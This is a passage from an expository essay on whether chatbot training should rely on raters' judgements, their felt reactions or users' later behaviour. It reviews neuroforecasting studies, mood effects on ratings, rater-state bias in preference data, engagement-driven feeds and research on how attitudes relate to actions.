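| How much of a video the public watched | 65.6% | 34.4% | 59.4% |

The advantages are small, and some may not be real. In the Kickstarter replication, 22 of the 36 projects missed their targets, so predicting failure for every project would have been right 61.1% of the time, the same accuracy as predictions from brain activity. That comparison is unfair if the researchers balanced the two outcomes before testing. They did this for individual choices, but they don't report doing so for outcomes on the website.

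In the first study, projects with a face in the picture reached their targets 83% of the time, compared with 50% for pictures of text and 17% for pictures of places. With 12 projects of each type, predicting success for faces and failure for places, and guessing on text, would have classified 26 of the 36 correctly (72%). Nobody could have known that rule in advance, so it isn't a fair comparison, but it shows how much a forecaster might learn from the stimulus without scanning anyone. Accumbens activity still added information when Genevsky and colleagues controlled for picture type.

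The viewing figures in the YouTube study dated from before the scans, so the study wasn't a forecast in the ordinary sense. Few participants recognised any of the videos, and the result was the same without those who did. The benefit of adding brain activity and ratings also depends on the measure. Adding them to the participants' own viewing raised the explained variation in how much people watched from 35% to 51%. But when Tong and colleagues tested the models on data left out of the fitting, the average error was the same with and without the additions. For how often people viewed a video, brain activity reduced the error by about 7% compared with ratings of feeling.

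Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, tested whether early reactions are widely shared. They took scans from the two projects and recruited new online judges, 2,956 for the films and 992 for the videos. Accumbens and prefrontal activity together explained 25% of the variation in the judges' preferences for the films and 22% for the videos. In both cases, the significant effect came from the accumbens. The scanned participants' choices explained 10% for the films and less than 1% for the videos. The researchers then divided the judges by how closely they matched the scanned group in traits such as age, education and income. For the films, the scanned group's choices explained nearly as much variation as brain activity among the most similar quarter of judges (19% against 21%), but much less among the least similar (8% against 23%).

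This suggests that a developer whose raters closely resemble its users gains less from measuring early reactions. The online judges' preferences also correlated only weakly with what had happened on the real websites (0.12 for the films and 0.24 for the videos). This is a puzzle for the theory, because the two sets of outcomes should be more alike if accumbens activity reflects a reaction that nearly everyone shares. However, these correlations are imprecise because there were so few films and videos, and the judges' task differed from real funding and viewing.

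All three papers share two authors, and the field is still small. *Central EEG Beta/Alpha Ratio Predicts the Population-Wide Efficiency of Advertisements* describes such studies as limited in number and scope. In other studies, the effects can be tiny. *Your Brain on the Movies* notes that the brain waves Boksem and Smidts recorded while people watched film trailers explained less than 2% of the variation in individual preferences or box-office success.

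It is also doubtful that the useful signal was a feeling. Participants in the Kickstarter and YouTube studies rated how they felt, and those ratings didn't forecast how many people would fund a project or view a video. Either people report their early reactions badly, or accumbens activity reflects something they don't consciously feel. *Human’s Intuitive Mental Models as a Source of Realistic Artificial Intelligence* describes an earlier study of microloans with a different result. The accumbens activity of 28 people forecast which loan appeals succeeded online, but so did their ratings of positive arousal (pleasant excitement), so asking people how they feel may sometimes replace a brain scan.

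Finally, the outcomes in these studies were funding and viewing, which measure popularity. A signal that forecasts popularity could help a developer make a chatbot more appealing to people other than its raters, but the signal would not show whether the chatbot's answers were true or whether users would later be glad they had followed them.

### When the feeling comes from somewhere else

The main objection to training on felt reactions is that something other than the response may have caused them. A rater who has slept badly may frown at everything. Psychologists call a feeling integral if it comes from the thing the person is judging and incidental if it comes from elsewhere. People can find it hard to tell which kind they are feeling.

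According to the theory of affect as information, people often evaluate something by asking themselves how they feel about it and taking the answer as evidence. This usually works, because good things tend to feel good, but it fails when people mistake a mood they already had for a reaction to what they are evaluating. The theory predicts that this error should shrink if something reminds them of the mood's real cause.

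Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore tested both predictions in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). In one experiment, 61 students described a recent happy or sad event, and in the other, an interviewer questioned 84 people. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, describes the interviews, which became famous as the weather study. A research assistant telephoned students at the University of Illinois either on the first sunny days of spring or on rainy days during a dull spell. She either didn't mention the weather, mentioned it in passing or told them that the study was about it, before asking how satisfied they were with their lives. Students were about 1.7 points more satisfied on sunny days, on a ten-point scale, when she hadn't mentioned the weather, but the difference disappeared when she had.

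An effect of 1.7 points is implausibly large. As Simonsohn points out, people who married in the past year differ from people widowed in the past year by about 1.5 points on the same scale. Later studies with far more data found almost no effect. Feddersen and colleagues matched weather records to 90,000 answers from an Australian survey and found an effect of roughly zero. Lucas and Lawless found none among about a million people in the United States, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season.

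Schwarz told Simonsohn that the 1983 study was about misattributed mood, that weather was only a way to change mood, and that the large surveys never measured mood. Nine replications by Yap and colleagues are a better response to this objection because they examined the effect of mood itself. Lucas reports that their samples were five to ten times as large as those in the original studies, which averaged 11 people per condition. Across the nine replications, the effect was around 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the original average.

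Mood therefore seems to have a weak effect on how people judge their lives, though Simonsohn adds that the theory of affect as information may still be right. *Affect and satisfaction time dependency* tracked people's feelings and satisfaction from moment to moment. It found that the two were related over time, as the theory predicts, but a shared cause could produce the same pattern.

It is unclear how much of this applies to rating chatbots. People have years of knowledge about their own lives, such as whether they have a job or a partner, which may limit how much the weather affects their answers. A rater choosing between two goldfish poems has much less information to rely on. But raters usually compare two responses within a few minutes and in the same mood, which removes part of the problem.

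### Which moods distort a comparison

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, extend the Bradley-Terry model to include rater state, the mood, stress or fatigue a rater is in while judging. In their version, a response has a different score in each state. The probability that a rater in state $s$ prefers response A to response B is

$$P_s(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A(s) - r_B(s)\big), \qquad \sigma(g) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

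The reward model never sees the state, so it learns from the average of these probabilities over all the states the raters were in.

The formula shows when a mood is harmless. Suppose that a cheerful rater adds the same amount $m$ to both scores. The gap is then

$$(r_A + m) - (r_B + m) = r_A - r_B$$

and the mood cancels. The rater likes both responses more but is no more likely to choose A. A rating of a single response has no such protection. If a cheerful rater scores everything ten points higher out of 100, those points go straight into the data.

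A mood distorts a comparison only if it changes the gap. Imagine that someone writes to a chatbot after a break-up. Response A is kind but suggests some practical steps, and response B only reassures. Calm raters put A ahead by 1. Raters worn down by a day of distressing material find the reassurance more appealing, and for them B gains 1.5, which makes the gap −0.5. If half the labels come from each state, A's choice rate is

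$$\bar{P} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-0.5) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.731) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.378) \approx 0.554$$

and a reward model that fits this rate exactly learns a gap of

$$\ln\frac{0.554}{0.446} \approx 0.22$$

Calm raters alone would choose A 73.1% of the time. The mixture of raters chooses it 55.4% of the time, and the reward model gives the two responses almost equal scores. Collecting a million more labels from the same mixture would make the estimate of 0.22 more precise but would not bring it closer to 1.

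Even moods that push in opposite directions don't cancel completely. If half the raters have a gap of 2 and half have a gap of 0, the average gap is 1, but the choice rate is 69.0% and the learned gap is about 0.80. The learned gap is smaller than the average because the probability curve flattens as the gap widens, so moving from 1 to 2 raises the choice rate by less than moving from 1 to 0 lowers it.

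Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a milder illustration. Suppose strain affects a fifth of the labels and makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of response. If two responses would otherwise be chosen equally often, the favoured one is now chosen 53% of the time instead of 50%, a score gap of 0.12. Training can magnify this effect. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of the favoured response by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $\lambda = 1$ the odds rise by about 13%, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ they more than triple.

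Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and distressing prompts may also be in similar states. That would reduce the independent information in the labels without changing the size of the average shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters, in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. If the held-out labels came from the same raters, testing the reward model on them wouldn't expose a shared bias.

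These numbers are illustrative, and the paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for an audit. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of such a shift among preference raters. The documented strain is mainly among content moderators and safety labellers, who see large amounts of violent and abusive material with little support. The same people may also rank chatbot responses, or the ranking tasks may include prompts about abuse and self-harm, but public sources rarely show who does which work.

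They predict that strained raters favour responses that offer immediate, unconditional reassurance and delay any advice. The most direct test would be whether a rater's preference for such responses grows with exposure to distressing content, but only developers and their vendors hold the records this requires. Their other predictions concern the finished models. For instance, models trained on strained raters' preferences should be more reassuring than usual when users are in distress, but not when users ask for facts.

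To measure this, the audit would give each model 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases. It would then record features such as how early reassurance comes and how much of the response is advice. A pilot would test these measures on three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model, from successive stages of its training.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the pilot can't show that raters' moods caused anything. Another AI model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3, so any link to human moods would be indirect. A model could also be more reassuring towards grieving users because its developer wanted that, or because calm raters thought it was right. Only the exposure records, or an experiment comparing raters' choices under normal and stressful conditions, could distinguish between these explanations.

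### Separating the state from the reaction

Defenders of felt reactions can reply that moods already affect ordinary labels, where nobody can see them, and that measuring feelings is a way to detect them. Suppose a rater's measured feeling after reading a response is the sum of their mood and their reaction. Measuring their feeling just before they read the response gives the mood alone, and subtracting it leaves the reaction. Repeating this baseline measurement before every response accounts for mood changes during the session.

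Counterbalancing, which means varying the order so that neither response always comes first, removes a steady drift even without baselines. Suppose that a rater's mood falls by $d$ between the first response and the second. Raters who see A first will overstate A's advantage by $d$, and raters who see B first will understate it by $d$. With equal numbers in each order, the average is correct:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a - b + d) + (a - b - d)\big] = a - b$$

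Here $a$ and $b$ are the true reactions to A and B. Tong and colleagues used controls of this kind. They showed the videos in one of two opposite orders, varied which end of the rating scale came first, and measured each person's ratings relative to that person's average. The last step removes differences between cheerful and gloomy people, but not the effect of a change in mood halfway through.

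These methods can distort what they measure. An infuriating first response may still be affecting the rater when they read the second, so the baseline taken between them is partly a reaction to the first. Frequent questions about mood can also change the answers. Lucas describes an experiment in which people reported more variation in their personality when asked about several situations than when asked about one.

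Subtracting the baseline also corrects only for a mood that shifts every reaction by the same amount, and comparing two responses already cancels that. It can't correct for the strain in the break-up example, which changed how raters felt about one response relative to the other. To account for that strain, a developer would use the baseline to record each rater's state, randomly assign the same pairs to raters at the start and end of their shifts, and estimate the gap separately for calm and strained raters. The developer would then find a gap of 1 for calm raters and −0.5 for strained raters, instead of a single gap of 0.22.

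The developer would still have to decide which gap to train on. For most prompts the calm raters are the obvious choice. But someone writing to a chatbot after a break-up isn't calm, and the strained raters may have a better idea of how response A would feel to that person.

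## The case for what people do

Someone who asks a chatbot for help after a break-up may then try a step it suggested, write back for more reassurance, or close the app and phone a friend. Some people think developers should learn from this later behaviour. Because the actions are the user's own, developers don't have to guess how well a paid rater's mood matches that of a stranger in distress.

Actions can also have consequences for the user. Praising a chatbot's draft of a letter to a landlord takes one click, but sending it could lose the tenant their deposit. The tenant can send the letter without knowing why it seems good enough, so the record is free of the made-up reasons that distorted choices in the jam and poster studies. Records of actions are also plentiful, because users act without being asked. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan note in *The Challenge of Understanding What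 Users Want* (2022) that online platforms collect orders of magnitude more data by watching users than by surveying them.

### Preferences revealed by choices

The idea that actions show what people want has a long history in economics. In 1938 most economists thought nobody could measure utility. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), Paul Samuelson therefore set out to rebuild the theory of consumer demand from observable choices alone.

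Suppose apples and pears cost $1 each, and a shopper with $10 buys eight apples and two pears. Four apples and six pears would also have cost $10, so the shopper has revealed a preference for the first basket over the second. The next week, pears cost $2 and the shopper spends $16 on four apples and six pears. The first basket would have cost only $12. The shopper has chosen each basket when the other was affordable, which breaks Samuelson's consistency rule, the weak axiom of revealed preference. If apples had gone up to $2 instead of pears, the second basket would have cost $14 and the first $18, so a shopper with $14 could have bought the second without breaking the rule.

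Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stronger version of the rule has the same implications for demand as ordinary utility theory. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Economists use such functions to predict choices they haven't observed, much as a reward model uses raters' comparisons to score new responses. But unlike the shopper, who pays for the basket and has to eat what is in it, a rater who picks a letter for somebody else's landlord has nothing at stake in the choice.

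Developers need only claim that choices are good evidence of preferences. Some economists go further and treat a preference as nothing more than a pattern of choices. Hausman's point that choices also depend on beliefs counts against this stronger view. In Beck's example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. Concluding that Sam likes wasabi would lead to poor predictions about what Sam will eat next.

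Amartya Sen made a broader objection in "Behaviour and the Concept of Preference" (1973), arguing that people may follow moral codes and social conventions even when these conflict with their preferences. In "Internal Consistency of Choice" (1993), Sen described a dinner guest who would like an apple but politely leaves the last one in the basket. If there had been two, the guest would have taken one. The guest chooses nothing over an apple in one case and an apple over nothing in the other, although their taste for apples is the same in both.

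Chatbot use has similar problems. An employee may use a chatbot every day because their manager insists, and someone else may open one out of habit before considering whether it will help. As with raters' labels, accepting the better of two bad drafts doesn't show that the user likes it, and over time people can adapt to poor options. In *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, criticises Sen's use of this idea, which it describes as the claim that people with few options may lower their expectations and accept their lot. A user who has learned to expect vague answers may stop asking for precise ones, and a developer could mistake this for satisfaction.

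### Choosing examples or writing instructions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people convey their preferences to an AI model better through choices or through written instructions. They analysed data from 267 US adults, who each first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Participants could see summary figures for each lottery, such as the average payment and the chance of winning the top prize. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them, and could look back at their choices while writing.

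The researchers set up two agents for each person, both running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One received the person's 13 choices and the other the instructions. Each agent then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new but similar pairs and was scored on the proportion it got right. Participants made their own choices in these pairs without knowing that the researchers would use them for scoring. One decision, picked at random from their own or an agent's, determined their bonus, which gave them a reason to take each step seriously.

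| Information the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

Choices beat written instructions by three percentage points, which is statistically significant but amounts to less than half a question in 13. The difference looks larger relative to what the agent could predict without knowing anything about the person, since choices improved on that by nine points and instructions by six. Two well-selected choices were enough to match the instructions, but two easy ones weren't, probably because most people answer easy questions the same way.

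People's instructions did worse mainly because they left out useful information. When Claude wrote instructions based on a person's 13 choices, an agent that received only that text scored 73%, statistically indistinguishable from the score for the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. The main results were similar when Ellis and Huang used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the agent, although instructions written by GPT-5.4 were no better than those written by people.

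The agent with choices had the largest advantage over the agent with instructions among people whose preferences are hard to reduce to a simple rule. For example, someone might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a bigger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the bigger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both chances by four, so standard theory predicts the preference will stay the same. Among people who showed no such reversals, the two agents did about equally well. Each additional reversal lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with choices.

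Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with no difference for the rest. When Ellis and Huang asked participants which agent should decide for them, 44% of those for whom one agent was better picked the worse one, a result not statistically distinguishable from chance. A developer therefore can't assume that users who prefer to write instructions write ones that work well.

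The setting favoured choices in some ways. A lottery consists of a few prizes and probabilities, and the new questions closely resembled the old ones. Chatbot requests vary far more, and someone who always picks the shortest answer to a programming question may want a long answer about a diagnosis. The scoring also used choices as the standard, so if someone gambled impulsively in both rounds, an agent that reproduced the impulse would get full marks. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when impatience or a wish to look good makes someone's choices differ from their statements, it may be unclear which shows their true preferences.

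The written instructions are also closer to the stated priorities in the study by Chen and colleagues than to a considered judgement of a particular response. Those priorities didn't improve predictions of how people would score responses. A rater who reads two replies carefully and picks one gives an example, as the lottery players did when they chose. The lottery experiment therefore supports learning from examples over general descriptions, but it doesn't show that a user's clicks are better examples than a rater's reflective choices.

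### When more use means less benefit

Social media companies have long trained ranking algorithms on users' clicks and viewing times, and many users regret the time they spend on the platforms. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest eat nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

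Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically moves on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. It also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that leaving may be hard.

Let $v$ be the average value of an item to the reflective self, and $W$ the value of whatever else the user could do in that time. After each item, the reflective self wants another with probability $q$, and the item hooks the impulsive self with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". A session has a worthwhile part, with an average length of $1/(1-q)$ items, followed by an unwanted part with an average length of $p/(1-p)$. The user gains $v-W$ on each item in the worthwhile part and loses $W$ on each item in the unwanted part. The expected session length $T$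 and net benefit $S$ are therefore

$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

as long as $S$ isn't negative. If it is, the user stays away and both are zero. The table shows what happens when $v=3$ and $W=1$.

| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
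| More moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly beyond that | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions can double from 5 items to 10 either because the feed holds the reflective self's interest for longer or because it becomes more moreish. The first change doubles the benefit and the second halves it, but a platform that measures only session length can't tell which has happened. If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions get longer until the benefit reaches zero and the user quits. Someone who analysed only session lengths would see the most engaged users suddenly leave for no apparent reason.

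Long sessions can be a bad sign even when people aren't acting on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that takes ten messages to fix a spreadsheet, when it could have taken one, also increases its measured use.

Under this model, platforms can still use behaviour as a guide. If none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising session length comes close to maximising benefit. Moreish content can even leave users better off if it is also more valuable. To find out which case applies, a platform could check whether people with longer sessions report more satisfaction. It could also interrupt sessions to suggest a break. If many people then leave immediately, the impulsive self was probably keeping them there.

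Return visits are more informative than session length in this model, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. If sessions get longer while fewer people come back, the content is probably moreish. But a notification or a habit can get someone to open an app before they have thought about it, and the model leaves out habit formation. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, which someone who happily spends an evening on silly videos could reasonably dispute.

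### What Twitter's ranking showed people

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the tweets that Twitter (now X) selected for users with what those users said they wanted. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. The second list helps separate the algorithm's effect from that of users' choices about whom to follow.

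Participants saw the tweets from both lists in random order. For each tweet, they reported which emotions its author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also said whether it was hostile to the author's political opponents and how it changed their view of each side.

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and with a worse opinion of the other side, by 0.17. An earlier version of the paper reports that 62% of the political tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological list. For hostility, the figures were 46% and 38%.

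Users said they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.18 standard deviations. Across all tweets, they preferred the algorithm's selection by 0.06 standard deviations, so ranking by engagement conflicted with their stated preferences mainly on political tweets. But 0.06 is a small improvement for an algorithm that, in Twitter's own experiments, led people to spend more time on the platform.

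Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. These tweets expressed more happiness, less anger and less hostility than those the algorithm chose. But hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed, and fewer tweets came from people on that side. A developer that trained a chatbot on what users say they want could similarly end up with polite answers that seldom challenge the user's politics.

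This side effect may have arisen partly because the simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets per person. The algorithm had picked half of those for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile and the share from the reader's own side did not increase. Participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and some may have said they disliked angry tweets because that seemed the respectable answer.

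A later study suggests that it matters which behaviour is measured. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the personal values of 715 American users with the values expressed in posts. The posts people liked and reposted generally fitted their own values, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the user's party. For replies, the correlations were close to zero (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to argue. Yet X's algorithm gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. The evidence on replies is limited, since only 6.8% of engagement events were replies and the analysis of personal engagement covers just 961 events from 149 people.

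Training on behaviour can also change the people whose behaviour supplies the data. In a 2023 experiment reported in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. If a feed can do this, the clicks a system learns from are partly a result of its own earlier influence on users.

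### What a chatbot developer can observe

A chatbot has no feed to scroll through, but its developer can observe several things users do after a response. Users can do each of these for reasons that have little to do with whether the response was good.

| Behaviour | What it may show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying an answer | The user intends to use it | The user wants to check it elsewhere, show someone a mistake or use it in the false belief that it is correct |
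| Editing a draft | Which parts were wrong or unsuitable | The user has personal habits of style, or left facts out of the request |
| Returning | Earlier answers were useful | The user has a habit, an employer who requires it or a problem the last answer didn't solve |
| Cancelling a subscription | The product is no longer worth its price | The user has finished a project, lost income or found a cheaper product |

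Edits are unusually detailed because they show which words the user replaced and what they wrote instead. But the amount of editing is a poor measure of quality. People polish drafts that are nearly right and abandon hopeless ones without changing a word, so a developer that penalised every edit could end up favouring the worse drafts.

Users usually copy an answer before they know whether it will work. A tenant who copies a letter citing a repealed law leaves the same record as one who copies a sound letter. The difference appears only when the landlord replies, and the developer may never learn of the reply. The decision to copy, though it is behaviour, is therefore no better informed about the outcome than a rater's immediate judgement.

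Users return or cancel later, when they have had more chance to see whether the advice worked, but these actions are harder to trace to a cause. Someone who cancels after reading 600 answers may have left because of one disastrous answer, a gradual decline in quality or something unrelated to the answers. Not returning is also ambiguous, because a person may stay away after settling a tax question or after giving up on it. Even frequent returns don't prove enjoyment, since people can feel driven to seek out something that gives them little pleasure.

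An experiment can remove some of these confounds. If a developer randomly assigns users to two versions of a chatbot, each group should contain about the same proportion of people with strict employers, unfinished projects and money troubles. Any difference in how often the groups return must then come from the versions or from chance. But the version with more returns might be more useful, or just harder to stop using. To tell which, the developer could survey a small sample of each group, as Kleinberg and colleagues recommend for platforms, and give returns less weight if the changes that increase them also make people less satisfied.

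## How closely judgement, feeling and behaviour agree

Surveying users as well as counting their return visits is worthwhile only if satisfaction and visits often disagree. Psychologists have compared people's judgements, feelings and behaviour for almost a century, mostly in settings unlike chatbot use. Their results range from almost no relation to close agreement, and much of the variation comes from differences in what the researchers asked and when.

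### Attitudes and actions

In the early 1930s, when hostility to Chinese people was common in the United States, the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the country with a young Chinese couple. Only one of the 250 establishments they visited refused to serve them, according to *From Attitudes to Behaviour* (Armitage and Christian, 2003). LaPiere later wrote to the same places, and of the 128 that replied, 118 said they would not accept Chinese guests. The comparison is imperfect because the people who answered the letters may not have been the ones who met the couple, and because it is easier to refuse Chinese guests in a letter than to turn away a polite couple in person.

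In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies and found that attitudes generally correlated with behaviour at only about 0.15, and rarely above 0.30. Kruglanski, Baldner and colleagues (2018) describe some of his evidence in *A new perspective on the attitude-behavior relation*. Across 15 studies, employees' attitudes to their work correlated at 0.14 with their employers' ratings of their performance. In a study of factory workers, about 80% attended no union meetings, although 91% of those who stayed away had a favourable attitude to the union.

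Later reviews found a stronger link between attitudes and behaviour. *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995) combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38. *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) found a correlation of 0.52 across 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants.

Glasman and Albarracín's review comes closest to the raters' situation because it covers only attitudes to things people had just encountered, such as a new kind of puzzle or a proposed university exam. It also includes only behaviour that researchers observed, not behaviour that people reported themselves. Kraus found higher correlations between attitudes and behaviour in studies that used self-reports, perhaps because people try to keep their answers consistent. But almost all the experiments in Glasman and Albarracín's review took place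 in laboratories, mostly with students, and in 44% of conditions the behaviour came immediately after the attitude question. Participants had few of the distractions and competing demands that could stop a user from acting on an opinion.

### Matching the question to the act

Part of the gap comes from asking about one thing and observing another. *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (Ajzen and Fishbein, 1977) describes attitudes and behaviour by four elements: action, target, context and time. In the research it reviewed, relations were strong only when the attitude and the behaviour matched on at least the action and the target. Asking people about their attitude to religion, for instance, is a poor way to predict whether they will attend church this Sunday, because the question doesn't mention churchgoing.

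Attitudes can correlate much more strongly with behaviour when they are measured more specifically. Davidson and Jaccard found that women's general attitudes to contraception correlated at only 0.08 with whether they used the pill, while a more specific measure of attitude correlated at 0.57. Glasman and Albarracín found a smaller difference in the same direction. Attitudes to an act, such as voting for the exam, correlated with behaviour at 0.58, compared with 0.44 for attitudes to the exam itself.

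A developer who asks users whether they like a chatbot and then checks whether they opened it on Tuesday should expect only a weak relation between the two, even if users know what they think of it. Asking whether they plan to use it for this week's invoices would probably predict their behaviour better. The general question may still help predict total use over several months, because chance influences on single visits partly cancel out.

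Judgements predict behaviour better when the question is more specific, but that doesn't necessarily make them a better training signal. The behaviour may rest on a mistake, as when someone sends the letter that cites a repealed law.

### From correlations to pairs of responses

Reward models learn from pairs, so it helps to convert these correlations into the share of pairs that two signals put in the same order. Suppose that every response has a judgement score and a behaviour score, that both are normally distributed, and that they correlate at $r$. For two responses picked at random, the gap in judgement and the gap in behaviour also correlate at $r$. The signals agree when both gaps favour the same response, which happens with probability

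$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

With $r = 0$, the signals agree on half of pairs, as they would by chance. With $r = 0.5$, the arcsine is $\pi/6$, so they agree on two-thirds of pairs.

| Attitude and behaviour | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| General attitude to contraception, and use of the pill | 0.08 | 53% |
| Typical result in Wicker's review | 0.15 | 55% |
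| Average in Kraus | 0.38 | 62% |
| Average in Glasman and Albarracín | 0.52 | 67% |
| Specific attitude to contraception, and use of the pill | 0.57 | 69% |

If judgement and behaviour correlated at 0.5, a reward model that reproduced raters' judgements perfectly would still rank a third of random pairs differently from a ranking based on behaviour. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the two rankings would differ on one pair in seven.

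Judgement, feeling and behaviour disagree most often on pairs of responses that are close in quality. Suppose the correlation between judgement and behaviour is 0.5. When the gap in judgement between two responses is two standard deviations of the gaps between random pairs, behaviour favours the same response about 88% of the time. When the gap is a tenth as large, the figure is 55%. Two drafts by the same model are often close in quality, so a developer who compares them may see less agreement than the table suggests.

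The table is only a rough guide to preference data. Many of its correlations are across people, such as whether workers with more favourable attitudes perform better. A developer needs to know whether the responses that users judge more favourably are also the ones they act on, and the correlation across responses could be higher or lower.

Noise also makes signals look less closely related than they are. In the standard correction for it, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Reliability is the share of variation that isn't noise. Suppose that a rating has a reliability of 0.6, a single return visit has a reliability of 0.4, and the true correlation is 0.7:

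$$0.7 \times \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.34$$

The formula for pairs gives 61% agreement for the observed correlation and 75% for the true one. The main problem was having only one rating and one visit per person, but a developer who saw only the lower figure might conclude that satisfied users often don't return.

### Feelings predict play, and reasons predict work

Whether feelings or reasons predict behaviour better seems to depend on why people act. Millar and Tesser tested this in two experiments, published in 1986 and 1989 and included in Glasman and Albarracín's review. Participants tried several kinds of puzzle and concentrated either on how the puzzles made them feel or on why they liked or disliked them. They rated the puzzles, then either played with them freely or used them to practise for a test of analytical ability. The table gives the correlation between ratings and behaviour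 in each experiment.

| Participants concentrated on | Free play | Practice for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings | 0.34 and 0.44 | 0.18 and 0.13 |
| Reasons | 0.01 and 0.32 | 0.42 and 0.48 |

Each group had only 17 or 20 people, so the individual figures are imprecise. Across all the studies that Glasman and Albarracín reviewed, the correlation averaged 0.56 when the focus matched the purpose of the behaviour and 0.23 when it didn't. The effect weakened when they controlled for other differences between studies and was statistically significant in only some of those analyses.

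If the pattern holds for chatbots, how much a user enjoys a story should predict whether they ask for another, while their reasons for trusting a tax calculation should predict whether they file a return based on it. A developer who collected only enjoyment or only reasons for both tasks would then predict users' behaviour badly in one of them.

In an experiment by Sengupta and Fitzsimons, described in the same review, participants read favourable information about a product and evaluated it. Among those who had analysed their reasons, evaluations correlated at 0.54 with an immediate choice but at only 0.27 with a choice five days later. Without the analysis, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.49. This fits the idea that giving reasons shifts an attitude temporarily. It also fits the poster study, where ratings correlated at 0.60 with the women's immediate choices whether or not they had given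 reasons, and the difference in satisfaction appeared weeks later. In some of the other experiments, however, giving reasons made no difference or even strengthened the link.

### Remembered pain and return visits

The cold-water experiment showed that people's choices can depart from the total of their momentary feelings. In 1996 Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman found something similar in hospital patients. During a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, 154 people rated their pain every minute. Afterwards they judged their total pain.

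The patients were judging the total pain of procedures that lasted from four minutes to more than an hour, but their judgements had almost no correlation with length (0.03). The judgements had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the pain at the worst moment and the pain during the last three minutes.

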